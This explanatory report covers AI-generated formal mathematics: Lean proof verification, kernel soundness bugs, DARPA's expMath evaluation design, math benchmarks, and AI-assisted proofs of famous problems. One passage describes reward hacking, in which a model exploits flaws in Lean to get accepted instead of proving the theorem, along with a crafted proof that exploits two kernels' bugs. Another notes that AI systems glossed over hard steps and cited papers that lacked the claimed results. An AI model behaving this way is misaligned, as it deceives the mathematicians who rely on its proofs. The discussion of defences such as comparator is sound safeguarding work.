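The second theorem is false, because 7 leaves remainder 3. Lean warns the user about the gap in `helper`, but it shows check marks for `seven` because that theorem's own proof has no gap. In a project with thousands of files, the two theorems might be far apart.

The command `#print axioms seven` reveals the problem by listing every axiom the theorem relies on, including those used by its lemmas. Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom that can prove anything, so it appears in the list. A complete proof should need at most Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, they let a proof treat equivalent statements as equal, choose an element from any nonempty collection, and treat objects as equal after grouping them.

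The command also shows any axioms a user has added, like those in five of Theo's formalizations. Someone has to read these, because an added axiom can be as strong as the theorem.

Lean files can also run programs while Lean processes them, and a hostile program could interfere with the checking. The Lean manual distinguishes honest mistakes from malicious proofs, and it counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This is a sensible precaution, because a model rewarded whenever Lean accepts its work may learn to exploit a flaw in Lean instead of finding a proof.

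For such cases, the Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator. A person first writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file and specifies which axioms the proof may use. Comparator then processes the submitted proof in a sandbox, where it can't affect the rest of the computer, and exports the result as plain data. Outside the sandbox, comparator checks that the theorem matches the trusted statement and runs the proof through the kernel again. It can also check the proof with nanoda, an independent kernel written in the programming language Rust.

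Even this works only if the software has no serious bugs. The flaw behind the bogus Fermat proof from Trail of Bits was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up strings of text. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs in the kernel itself within a week. Patrick Hulin found one of them with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). That bug didn't affect comparator.

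The other bug was that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) warns that a malicious program could use this to prove any theorem at all. Nanoda made the missing check, but older versions had an unrelated bug. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel flaw, demonstrated a proof that exploited both bugs.

The nanoda bug had become known shortly before. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* records that Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model involved had seen the report about nanoda.

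Independent kernels protect well against accidents. If each of two kernels wrongly accepts one bad proof in 10,000, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only one in 100 million. Kumar's example shows that this calculation doesn't apply to a proof designed to deceive, because its designer can combine a flaw in one kernel with a flaw in the other. But both flaws must exist at the same time, and anyone running up-to-date versions of both programs would have rejected Kumar's example.

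Lean's kernel is small enough that programmers can write their own versions. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that Lean can export a proof with enough information for an outside program to check it. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes one such program, argues that independent versions are necessary because ordinary testing tends to miss the worst kernel bugs, which occur in situations the developer never considered. The published version, *Lean4Lean* (2026), reports that the program can check all of Mathlib and is 20 to 50 percent slower than the official kernel.

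By late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of programs that check Lean proofs, listed 36 entries. One was written in COBOL, and some were variants of others. Fifteen entries, including the official kernel and nanoda, rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test. Several others accepted at least one.

Running another kernel takes little time. Nanoda checked the 17-million-line Riemann proof in less than 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities also checked it with two other programs, con-leche and con-ron. Both programs have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

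When several kernels accept a proof, any remaining error is usually in the theorem's statement. If the trusted file contains `lemma_A_wrong`, every correct kernel will accept the one-step proof.

### Turning Lean back into readable mathematics

Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's last theorem is 129 pages long. Claude's Lean version has about 100,000 lines for each of those pages. Part of the difference is background that Wiles could cite, but much of it is detail that no mathematician would want to read.

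Gauss's code has the same problem. Hariharan and colleagues found proofs hundreds of lines long, alongside proofs of trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. Gauss repeated similar arguments instead of turning them into a lemma, and it proved special cases of theorems already in Mathlib. It also introduced many small definitions with few supporting lemmas. Matthew Ballard had remarked on the "monster proof bodies" in Gauss's earlier work when Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, asked Lean users for ideas on making the system useful.

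A language model can translate Lean into English line by line, but the result would be a very long English proof. The harder task is deciding what to leave out. The length of a step is a poor guide to its importance. In the proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, the crucial idea is to consider the number 4·p1···pk − 1, which takes one line to define. A summary that kept the longest parts of the formal proof could easily omit it.

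Software can make a proof somewhat easier to follow by presenting it as a graph of linked lemmas, like the one for Marton's conjecture. The graph begins with the main theorem and the few results it uses directly, and a reader who doubts one of those results can open its proof and ignore the rest. This works well if the lemmas are natural, but if a machine has divided the argument in an odd way, the graph will have the same odd divisions.

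Another approach is to write the prose along with the code. Blueprints do this, as do the descriptions in Prove2Me, which help agents find theorems to reuse. Anthropic also published a written walk-through of the Fermat proof. Readers of that proof have an unusual advantage because Claude followed an existing exposition, whereas a new proof found by a machine may have no human version.

Even when there is a human-written version of a proof, it can be hard to tell what the machine did. In April 2026 Hariharan and colleagues were still investigating how closely Gauss's proof followed their blueprint. Viazovska's theorem was already well established, and they had started the project partly to understand her argument better and to build a library that others could use. Gauss's verified proof gave them only part of what they wanted. Hariharan told Scientific American that the team had also planned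 to use some of the remaining work for a student's undergraduate thesis.

An article in Mint is more positive, reporting that Gauss's work has improved mathematicians' understanding of the tools in Viazovska's proofs. Both accounts could be right, since people may learn a lot from reorganizing the code. But Hariharan and colleagues found that shortening the code from 80,000 lines to 60,000 was harder than generating it, and they are still rewriting it to meet Mathlib's standards.

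Checking an informal version is difficult too, because Lean can't verify that a paragraph of English explains a proof correctly. One possible test is to have another system rewrite the Lean proof from the paragraph. If it fails, the explanation may be missing something important, but the explanation may still be bad even if it succeeds, because a strong prover can fill large gaps by itself. A weaker prover would be a stricter test because, like a graduate student, it would need more of the argument written out.

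## Measuring success: held-out lemmas and a hundredfold speed-up

DARPA plans to test decomposition, formalization and informalization in one exercise. An evaluator removes one or more lemmas from a research paper or textbook. The system reads the rest and must propose the missing lemma or an equivalent, state it in a language such as Lean, prove it and explain the proof in words. In its solicitation, DARPA likens this to cross-validation, a machine-learning method in which researchers hide part of their data and check whether a model can predict it. The test requires little new material because published mathematics supplies both the problems and the answers.

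The lemmas are to come from at least three fields, and DARPA pairs each field with a famous problem: partial differential equations (the Navier–Stokes equations), number theory (the Riemann hypothesis) and computational complexity (P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check). The sources range from introductory graduate textbooks to research papers. An evaluation every six months allows six in three years. The first was due around September 2026, but no results are public.

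### Removing Lemma B

Lemma B from the prime-number example states that any number leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 3. If an evaluator deletes it from the proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3, the end of the proof still says that N has such a prime factor "by Lemma B". That nearly states the lemma, so the evaluator has to edit that sentence too. Lemma A is another clue, since its only use is to prove Lemma B. Lemma C still contains the number N, the only part of the proof that takes much imagination. Lemma B is therefore far easier to recover than Lemma C, but a simple count of successes would give them equal weight.

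A system might respond with any of these statements, all of them true:

| Proposed lemma | Compared with Lemma B |
|---|---|
| If no prime factor of n leaves remainder 3, then n doesn't either | The same claim, turned around |
| A number that leaves remainder 3 has an odd number of prime factors that do, counting repeats | Stronger |
| The number N in Lemma C has a prime factor that leaves remainder 3 | A special case |
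| For every number, there is a larger prime that leaves remainder 3 | The theorem itself, reworded |

Any evaluator would accept the first. The second is stronger than Lemma B, and some mathematicians would prefer it. (For example, 27 = 3 × 3 × 3 leaves remainder 3.) The third is enough for this theorem but useless for any other, and DARPA wants reusable lemmas. The fourth should fail, even though it completes the proof more directly than the others.

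Lean can't decide which of them are equivalent to Lemma B, because in ordinary logic any two proved statements are equivalent:

```lean
theorem same (P Q : Prop) (hP : P) (hQ : Q) : P ↔ Q :=
  ⟨fun _ => hQ, fun _ => hP⟩
```

P and Q are any two statements, hP and hQ are their proofs, and ↔ means "if and only if". Once a system has proved its lemma, this theorem proves it equivalent to Lemma B and to Fermat's last theorem.

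When mathematicians call two lemmas equivalent, they usually mean that each follows easily from the other. Evaluators could approximate this by giving a weak prover one minute to derive Lemma B from the proposed lemma and another minute to do the reverse. The first statement in the table should pass in both directions. The second implies Lemma B at once, since an odd number can't be zero, but deriving it from Lemma B takes more work. A strong prover would be useless for this test because it could prove either statement from scratch.

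Evaluators could instead check whether the rest of the paper's proof works with the new lemma. All four statements pass that check, so someone would still have to judge whether a lemma is too narrow or merely restates the theorem.

A system may also find a different proof that doesn't use Lemma B. Mathlib already contains Dirichlet's theorem, which immediately implies the result about remainder 3. A mathematician would be content with this proof, but the system would fail a test that requires Lemma B. The same is likely to happen with research papers. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems ten unpublished research problems, and on three of them at least one system produced an argument that differed from the human proof.

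*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question of equivalence by fixing each statement in advance. Mathematicians wrote the statements of 341 results from 24 advanced sources in Lean. An AI agent then receives the informal proof and has to formalize it, including any definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks. The same problems tend to be hard for the leading models, whose success depends less on the field than on whether they can supply the missing definitions and lemmas. A low score on DARPA's partial differential equations could therefore reflect gaps in Mathlib as much as difficult mathematics.

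Fewer tests measure how well a system proposes lemmas. *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes a system that proposed 4,028 lemmas of the kind mathematicians take for granted but Mathlib lacks. However, the resulting benchmark tests only whether models can prove these lemmas. Lean has confirmed that the statements are well formed, but a well-formed statement may still be false or useless.

### The 90 percent target

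DARPA wants systems to "correctly predict and prove lemmas in 90% of evaluation problems". If success also requires formalizing the lemma and explaining its proof, a system must complete four steps on each problem. Assuming the steps are independent and equally hard, it must succeed at each about 97.4 percent of the time, because 0.974⁴ is about 0.90.

A test of reasonable size can't show very precisely whether a system has reached the target. Suppose it succeeds on 90 lemmas out of 100. If its true success rate is p, then about 95 percent of the time its score will lie within

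1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100)

of p. A score of 0.90 satisfies this for every p between about 0.83 and 0.94. A system with a true rate of 85 percent would score 90 or more in roughly one test in ten. If ten teams had systems that good and their results were independent, there would be about a 65 percent chance that at least one of them appeared to reach the target.

The calculation treats the 100 lemmas as unrelated. If evaluators take five lemmas from each of 20 papers, a system that misinterprets a paper's main definition may fail all five. If results on lemmas from the same paper have a correlation of 0.5, 100 lemmas give about as much information as 33 unrelated ones, and the range widens to roughly 75 to 96 percent.

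Testing more lemmas narrows the range, but slowly. With 400 unrelated lemmas and the same score, the range is about 87 to 93 percent. If two mathematicians each spend an hour judging every answer, 400 lemmas take 800 hours for each system. DARPA seems to have anticipated this problem, since it set the TA2 teams their own target of getting the most precise estimate for the resources they use. Testing one lemma from each of 100 papers gives a more precise estimate than testing five from each of 20.

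### A hundred times faster than whom?

The speed target is a solution time 100 times shorter than a graduate student needs to repeat the solution by hand. If the student takes 50 hours, the system's target is 30 minutes.

The system's time limit depends heavily on what "repeating" means. A student working through the published proof might take five hours, which would give the system three minutes, but a student who has to find the lemma and prove it without help might take 50 hours. The student's specialty matters too, since someone who works on the Navier–Stokes equations will prove a lemma about fluids much faster than a number theorist will. In its answers to bidders, DARPA required only that the participants be graduate students or more senior mathematicians. It also told prospective TA1 teams to begin such comparisons ideally within a year, so those teams will collect some of the human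 times themselves.

Evaluators could easily exaggerate the speed-up by timing only the lemmas the system solves. Suppose ten lemmas would each take a student 50 hours, or 500 hours in all. A system that exactly meets both of DARPA's targets solves nine of them in 30 minutes each. If it fails to prove the tenth after another 30 minutes and the student has to do it, the work takes 5 + 50 = 55 hours. That is about nine times faster than the student working alone, although the system was 100 times faster on every lemma it solved. The lemma it fails to prove is likely to be a hard one, and if that lemma takes the student 200 hours, the overall gain is only about threefold.

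The choice of average can also mislead. Suppose a student takes 10 hours on one lemma and 100 on another, while the system takes one minute and 10 hours. The system is 600 times faster on the first and 10 times faster on the second, an average of 305. But it finishes the two together only 11 times faster.

Even an honest hundredfold gain applies to lemmas, not to whole projects. If proving lemmas takes 40 percent of the time a project needs, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of

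1 / (0.6 + 0.4/100) ≈ 1.7.

Proving lemmas ten times faster would make such a project almost 1.6 times faster overall, so going from ten to a hundred times adds little. Gains of this size already exist for part of the work. Caltech quotes a researcher, Meiburg, as saying that AI can do in half an hour the coding that might take a mathematician a couple of weeks. If a couple of weeks means 80 working hours, the coding goes 160 times faster, but the mathematician still has to decide what to compute and what the results mean.

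DARPA measures time but not money, so a team could finish sooner by splitting a problem among a thousand processors without improving its method. The comparison would be fairer if evaluators also reported the cost of each solution, including failed attempts.

### Lemmas the model has already seen

DARPA's example textbooks include Michael Sipser's 1996 introduction to the theory of computation and Michael Garey and David Johnson's 1979 guide to NP-completeness. Lecturers have taught from both for decades, and students have posted notes and solutions online. A language model that fills in a lemma removed from one of these books may be reproducing it from its training data.

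Memorized lemmas would inflate the score. If a system has memorized half the lemmas and gets all of those right, it needs to solve only 80 percent of the others to reach 90 percent overall. DARPA requires evaluators to plan how to include lemmas from outside the training data, but companies seldom disclose all of a model's training data, and the TA1 teams may build on any company's models.

Evaluators can reduce the risk by using papers that came out after a model finished training. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) does this, and is the public test most like DARPA's. It extracts lemmas from recent arXiv papers, and a language model adds the definitions and assumptions that each lemma needs to make sense on its own. Other models then get one attempt to prove each lemma in prose, and a language model judges the proofs.

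| Date of papers | Lemmas | Best model | Proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | about 240 | GPT-5 | 12.3% |
| February 2026 | 358 | GPT-5 | 29.6% |
| April 2026 | 120 | GPT-5.5 | 40.8% |

GPT-5 had the best score in both of the first two rounds, so its apparently rapid improvement must come at least partly from differences between the two sets of lemmas, changes to the procedure, or updates OpenAI made to the model without changing its name.

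The acceptance rate also depended heavily on which model judged the proofs. GPT-5.5 accepted 40.8 percent of its own proofs from the April round, while DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7 percent of them and Gemini 3.1 accepted 65.8 percent. In the first round, human experts read 44 proofs and agreed with 67 to 83 percent of those a model had accepted, depending on the model. Humans did not check the later rounds. DARPA's evaluators would avoid this problem if they checked proofs with Lean, but a language model that judges whether two lemmas are equivalent could be just as inconsistent.

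Using new papers doesn't eliminate the risk of leakage. Peyronnet and colleagues take the latest version of each paper regardless of when its authors first posted it, so a model may have seen an earlier version. Their test is also easier than DARPA's in one important way, because the models are told which lemma to prove.

### First Proof

Unpublished results are safer still. On February 5, 2026, 11 mathematicians launched a project called First Proof by posting ten problems they had recently solved, and they released their solutions eight days later. Harvard's *When you do the math, humans still rule* reports that publicly available models had solved two of the ten in preliminary tests.

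The February round was an informal experiment. Anyone could enter, and the organizers neither supervised the entrants nor graded their solutions. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems people had selected the best of a few attempts. The organizers wrote in *First Proof* (2026) that ten questions were too few for a benchmark. They made the next two rounds stricter.

| | February | June | October |
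|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Entrants | Organizers | Organizers |
| Who judged the proofs | Informal discussion | About 30 referees | About 30 referees |
| Systems graded | None | 4 | 5 |
| Best result | No official score | 6 or 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In June each system had 24 hours and received no human help. At least two referees read each proof without knowing which system had written it. They passed a proof if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that a few proofs were so close to this line that the scores are uncertain by about one problem. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven problems, and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four or five. ProofCouncil uses the same ChatGPT model but can consult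 Claude and Gemini when it gets stuck. Two extra problems out of ten are weak evidence that the consultation helped, and ProofCouncil cost much more.

Abouzaid and colleagues had also screened the problems, which made them harder than a random selection. They tested candidates on several models with a 30-minute limit, and none of the models solved any of the ten problems they kept. They rejected one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a search found a paper from which the answer quickly followed.

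According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level problems that were absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians. But an unpublished problem can still closely resemble published ones. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a proof from an earlier paper by the problem's author. Several solutions copied the paper's terminology and labels without citing it, which the organizers say would have counted as plagiarism in a human submission.

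The referees also noticed that the systems often wrote out routine steps in detail and hurried past the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. The formal proof DARPA requires would expose such gaps, since the kernel won't accept "standard arguments" in place of a proof, but it wouldn't show whose idea the system had used. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that the organizers responded in October by having referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

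The October round also penalized wrong proofs, which could score below zero on correctness. A system received zero if it left a problem blank or admitted that its result was partial. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the penalty accounts for the time a referee spends reading a bad proof. If a problem counts as solved when its average correctness score is at least 0.5, ProofCouncil solved nine, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Anthropic's Siege three and Humanize none. Siege left some problems blank. Because the problems and scoring changed between June and October, the rise from six or seven solved to nine doesn't measure how much the systems improved.

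Nine out of ten matches DARPA's 90 percent, but with so few problems the true rate could be anywhere from about 60 to 98 percent. First Proof also gives each system a precise statement and accepts a proof in prose, so ProofCouncil didn't have to think of the statement, which is the first thing DARPA's test requires, or translate anything into Lean. Abouzaid and colleagues say they don't yet have a concrete way to measure whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

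A set of problems is hard to reuse once the solutions are public. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) presents Ansatz, a system that passed all ten June problems by its developers' own criterion. Nine of the passes were for complete proofs, verified by a model rather than a panel of referees, and the tenth was for a partial result. The paper appeared in October, four months after the solutions. DARPA will have the same difficulty if evaluators share too much about each round with the teams.

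First Proof's problems also come from mathematicians who agreed to contribute and chose their own topics. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) argues for testing models on conjectures sampled at random from recent papers, so that the results reflect ordinary research better than a few celebrated successes do. Random sampling would suit expMath too, because an evaluator who picks lemmas by hand may favor ones that are short, self-contained and easy to grade.

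### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, from the research organization Epoch AI, began with 350 problems in four tiers, the hardest at research level. Each has a definite answer, such as a number, that software can check. This makes grading fast and consistent, but a system can earn full marks with a lucky guess or a flawed argument. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that outsiders had to buy access to the software that checked solutions to FrontierMath's separate set of open problems.

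The answers were less reliable than they seemed. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Epoch found errors in 42 percent of the 350 problems in a June 2026 review, then revised 135 and removed another 12. Experts had written these problems specifically for a test, so lemmas that evaluators cut out of papers are unlikely to be free of mistakes. If even five lemmas out of 100 are false or badly stated, a system has to succeed on 90 of the remaining 95, or almost 95 percent, to reach DARPA's target.

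Tests can also become too easy. Peyronnet and colleagues note that models have largely saturated the older school and undergraduate benchmarks, so they no longer distinguish between the best models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it claimed major progress in science and mathematics and quoted Greg Burnham of Epoch as saying that one era was ending and another beginning. DARPA's program lasts three years, so its evaluators may have to keep finding harder lemmas to learn anything from the tests.

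A newer test from Epoch uses unsolved problems. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a set of 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. Mathematicians have stated them in Lean, and a system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. There are no known solutions to leak, Lean's kernel checks the proofs, and a team can't improve its score by spending more. However, a low score could mean either that the system is weak or that the problems are too hard for anyone to solve.

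### Testing a co-author by itself

In First Proof and FrontierMath, as in DARPA's planned evaluations, the system works alone. This is an odd way to test what DARPA calls an "AI co-author", but when a person and a machine work together, it can be impossible to tell who did what. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), one mathematician finds it hard to tell whether an idea came from the AI or from their own discussion with it. OpenAI's first entries for First Proof had a similar problem, because people chose which attempts to present. DARPA's evaluations would give every system the same task and keep human skill out of the score. Human participants would only provide times for comparison.

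But a test of this kind misses much of what mathematicians use AI for. The early-career researchers describe understanding papers faster, writing code faster and getting stuck less often. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), about an interactive tool from Google, reports that the professional mathematicians who tried it used it to search unfamiliar literature and run numerical experiments, as well as to find proofs. Some made new discoveries with it, while others found it less useful. Neither source has a comparison group, so they can't show how much faster anyone's research went. But they suggest that a score for finding missing lemmas would be a poor guide to how useful a system is.

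One project in the program is instead a three-year study of experts using AI on unsolved problems, announced in UC Irvine News' *UC Irvine, USC receive $2.6 million DARPA grant for AI* (2025). The release has a misprinted date of May 18, 2025, almost two months before proposals were due. UCI Mathematics (2026) announced the award on May 19, 2026. Jesse Wolfson leads the study with Aravind Asok, a mathematician at the University of Southern California, and Alexa McLain, a research fellow in logic and philosophy at Irvine.

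The release confirms that DARPA selected the project for expMath but doesn't give its technical area. TA2 is much more likely, since the team will evaluate AI tools, not build them, in the three fields DARPA asked evaluators to cover. If so, DARPA has broadened its plans, because it originally ruled out studying such collaboration.

Twice a year, Wolfson's team will bring together about 20 mathematicians for a four-day workshop. Small groups will work on open problems while the team observes. Wolfson argues that the way to judge whether AI speeds up research is to see whether it helps mathematicians make progress on unsolved problems, because problems with known answers can't show this. This approach is closer to DARPA's stated goal than the held-out-lemma test, and leakage is hardly a concern because the problems have no known solutions.

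Progress on an open problem is much harder to measure, however. Four days will rarely be enough to solve one, so the researchers will have to judge partial results, and an idea that looks promising on the last day may turn out to be wrong a month later. The sample will also be small. If the mathematicians work in groups of four and half the groups use AI, six workshops would produce 15 groups with AI and 15 without. Suppose eight of the groups with AI made clear progress, compared with five of the others. If AI had no effect, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance nearly half the time. The tools will also change between workshops, so combining the results would mix several generations of AI.

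The study may be more useful for explaining how AI helps than for measuring how much it helps. Observers can record when a group adopts a lemma the AI proposed, how long the group takes to check it, and how often the group spends an afternoon on a plausible suggestion that doesn't work.

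## The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs as a test of DARPA's hypothesis

DARPA used Navier–Stokes, the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP only as labels for its three test fields and didn't ask any team to solve them. By early December 2026, less than nine months after the first known contract began, AI companies and their collaborators had announced solutions to two of the three problems, produced with AI. The announcements didn't come from the program's known teams, but they tested several of DARPA's assumptions.

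### Navier–Stokes

The open question about the Navier–Stokes equations was whether the speed at some point in a smooth three-dimensional flow can become infinite in finite time, despite the fluid's internal friction (viscosity). Mathematicians call this blow-up.

A much simpler equation shows how it can happen. Suppose a quantity y changes at the rate y² − y, where y² represents motion that reinforces itself and −y represents friction. If y starts at 1/2, it shrinks toward zero. If it starts at 2, it becomes infinite after about 0.7 units of time. A steady outside push can change the rate to y² − y + 1, which is always positive, and y then becomes infinite after about 2.4 units of time even if it starts at zero.

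An outside force can therefore make blow-up easier to produce. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offered $1 million in 2000 for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, allows a solver to include a smooth force when proving blow-up. Proving it without a force is a stronger result because it shows that a fluid can break down without one.

In September 2026 two groups announced results for forced fluid equations on the same day. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers proving blow-up for certain related fluid equations. Alpöge did this work in a personal capacity. He and Buckmaster built on an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been exploring for several years.

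OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives the reported cost as $15 million for 10,000 AI systems working in parallel, which works out to $1,500 per system.

A dispute over credit followed. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that some critics also claimed OpenAI had relied on earlier research more than it acknowledged. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing BBC coverage, reports that in December researchers still had less confidence in OpenAI's proof than in the Riemann proof.

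Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on November 20, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. It was probably an unforced blow-up. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, lists both the forced and unforced problems among those resolved with AI's help. Alpöge and Buckmaster's result received little attention because Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

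### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, the function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Euler had shown that this sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, so the function contains information about how the primes are distributed. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have the form a + b√−1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that at all its other zeros, a is 1/2.

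Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the number of primes below x, and the height of the wave grows roughly like xᵃ. If a is always 1/2, the standard estimate of the number of primes is never off by much more than √x. A zero with a = 3/4 could make the error about a thousand times larger when x is a trillion. When x is one million, the estimate is 78,628 primes and the true number is 78,498, an error of 130. The hypothesis guarantees an error below 550.

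Alpöge began working on the problem in earnest on October 6 and made his breakthrough on November 15, according to Head Topics. By the next day he also had a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions.

He started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 60 has at most 60 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there are at most six solutions. A zero is repeated if the polynomial's derivative is also zero there, as with (x − 3)², whose derivative, 2(x − 3), is also zero when x is 3.

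Whole numbers have no such derivatives, because there is no x to vary. Alpöge says he replaced them with a chain of transformations, and he credits Claude with working out the chain's length, which Claude suggested should be the square root of a quantity X in the argument. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) identifies the transformations as theta lifts, which convert one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He took his account of the parts he hadn't mastered from a machine-written summary, and wrote that it "might make zero sense".

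He published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the code before noon that day, and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University did so a few hours later, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. On November 21, the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

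Sutherland continued to test the proof and found that its five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. ENTER.CO reports that an independent rebuild on a computer with no network connection exactly reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof.

The joint certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland checked all five theorems, including some about the generalized version. The generalized version also has strong evidence, but the two organizations haven't formally endorsed it.

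### A human draft and an undecided prize

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo. Vakil described it as a proposed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, "all human, with no AI". The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Vakil had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing before announcing anything.

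Quanta notes that many number theorists were withholding judgment because an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed. Several people then used AI to look for mistakes and found possible problems, which Vakil reported publicly, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*. Masullo's draft is therefore not a second confirmed proof. If he can repair it, it may still be the better explanation, since a person worked out the argument and can answer questions about it.

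The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge is eligible for its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era." International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* gives the main conditions. The solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. A successful check in Lean doesn't satisfy any of these conditions by itself, but it should make acceptance easier.

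### P versus NP

P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly find a solution whenever it can quickly check one. Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) uses the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning some problems are much harder to solve than to check. The question was still open in late November.

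AI systems did make progress on an algebraic version that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. It compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 grid, each has more than six billion terms when written out in full. A standard shortcut gives the determinant in fewer than 1,000 multiplications and divisions, but nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

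Valiant conjectured that none exists, or more precisely, that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent of an n-by-n grid grows faster than any fixed power of n. Computer scientists write this conjecture as VP ≠ VNP. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs about four hours apart on November 23.

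Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bound in Anthropic's proof as roughly

exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)),

where c is some positive constant. A fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k × log n). The ratio of the two exponents is (c/k) × (log n)^(1/3), which eventually exceeds 1 however large k is, so the bound outgrows every fixed power. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and is slightly weaker. Both are far below 2ⁿ, the approximate cost of the best known method.

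The companies published their proofs in Lean as well as in papers. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's proof. But Anthropic's documentation states that "no human mathematician has checked the proof", as quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The checkers' acceptance makes an error in the formal proof unlikely, but a mathematician still needs to confirm that the formal statements match the claims in the 70-page paper.

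Valiant's conjecture doesn't settle P versus NP. Varun Kanade of Oxford told New Scientist that P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods. Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP rose only from 95 to 96 percent. He had lowered it from 97 percent after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic puzzles. Independent researchers were still examining that refutation when OpenAI announced it in October, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026).

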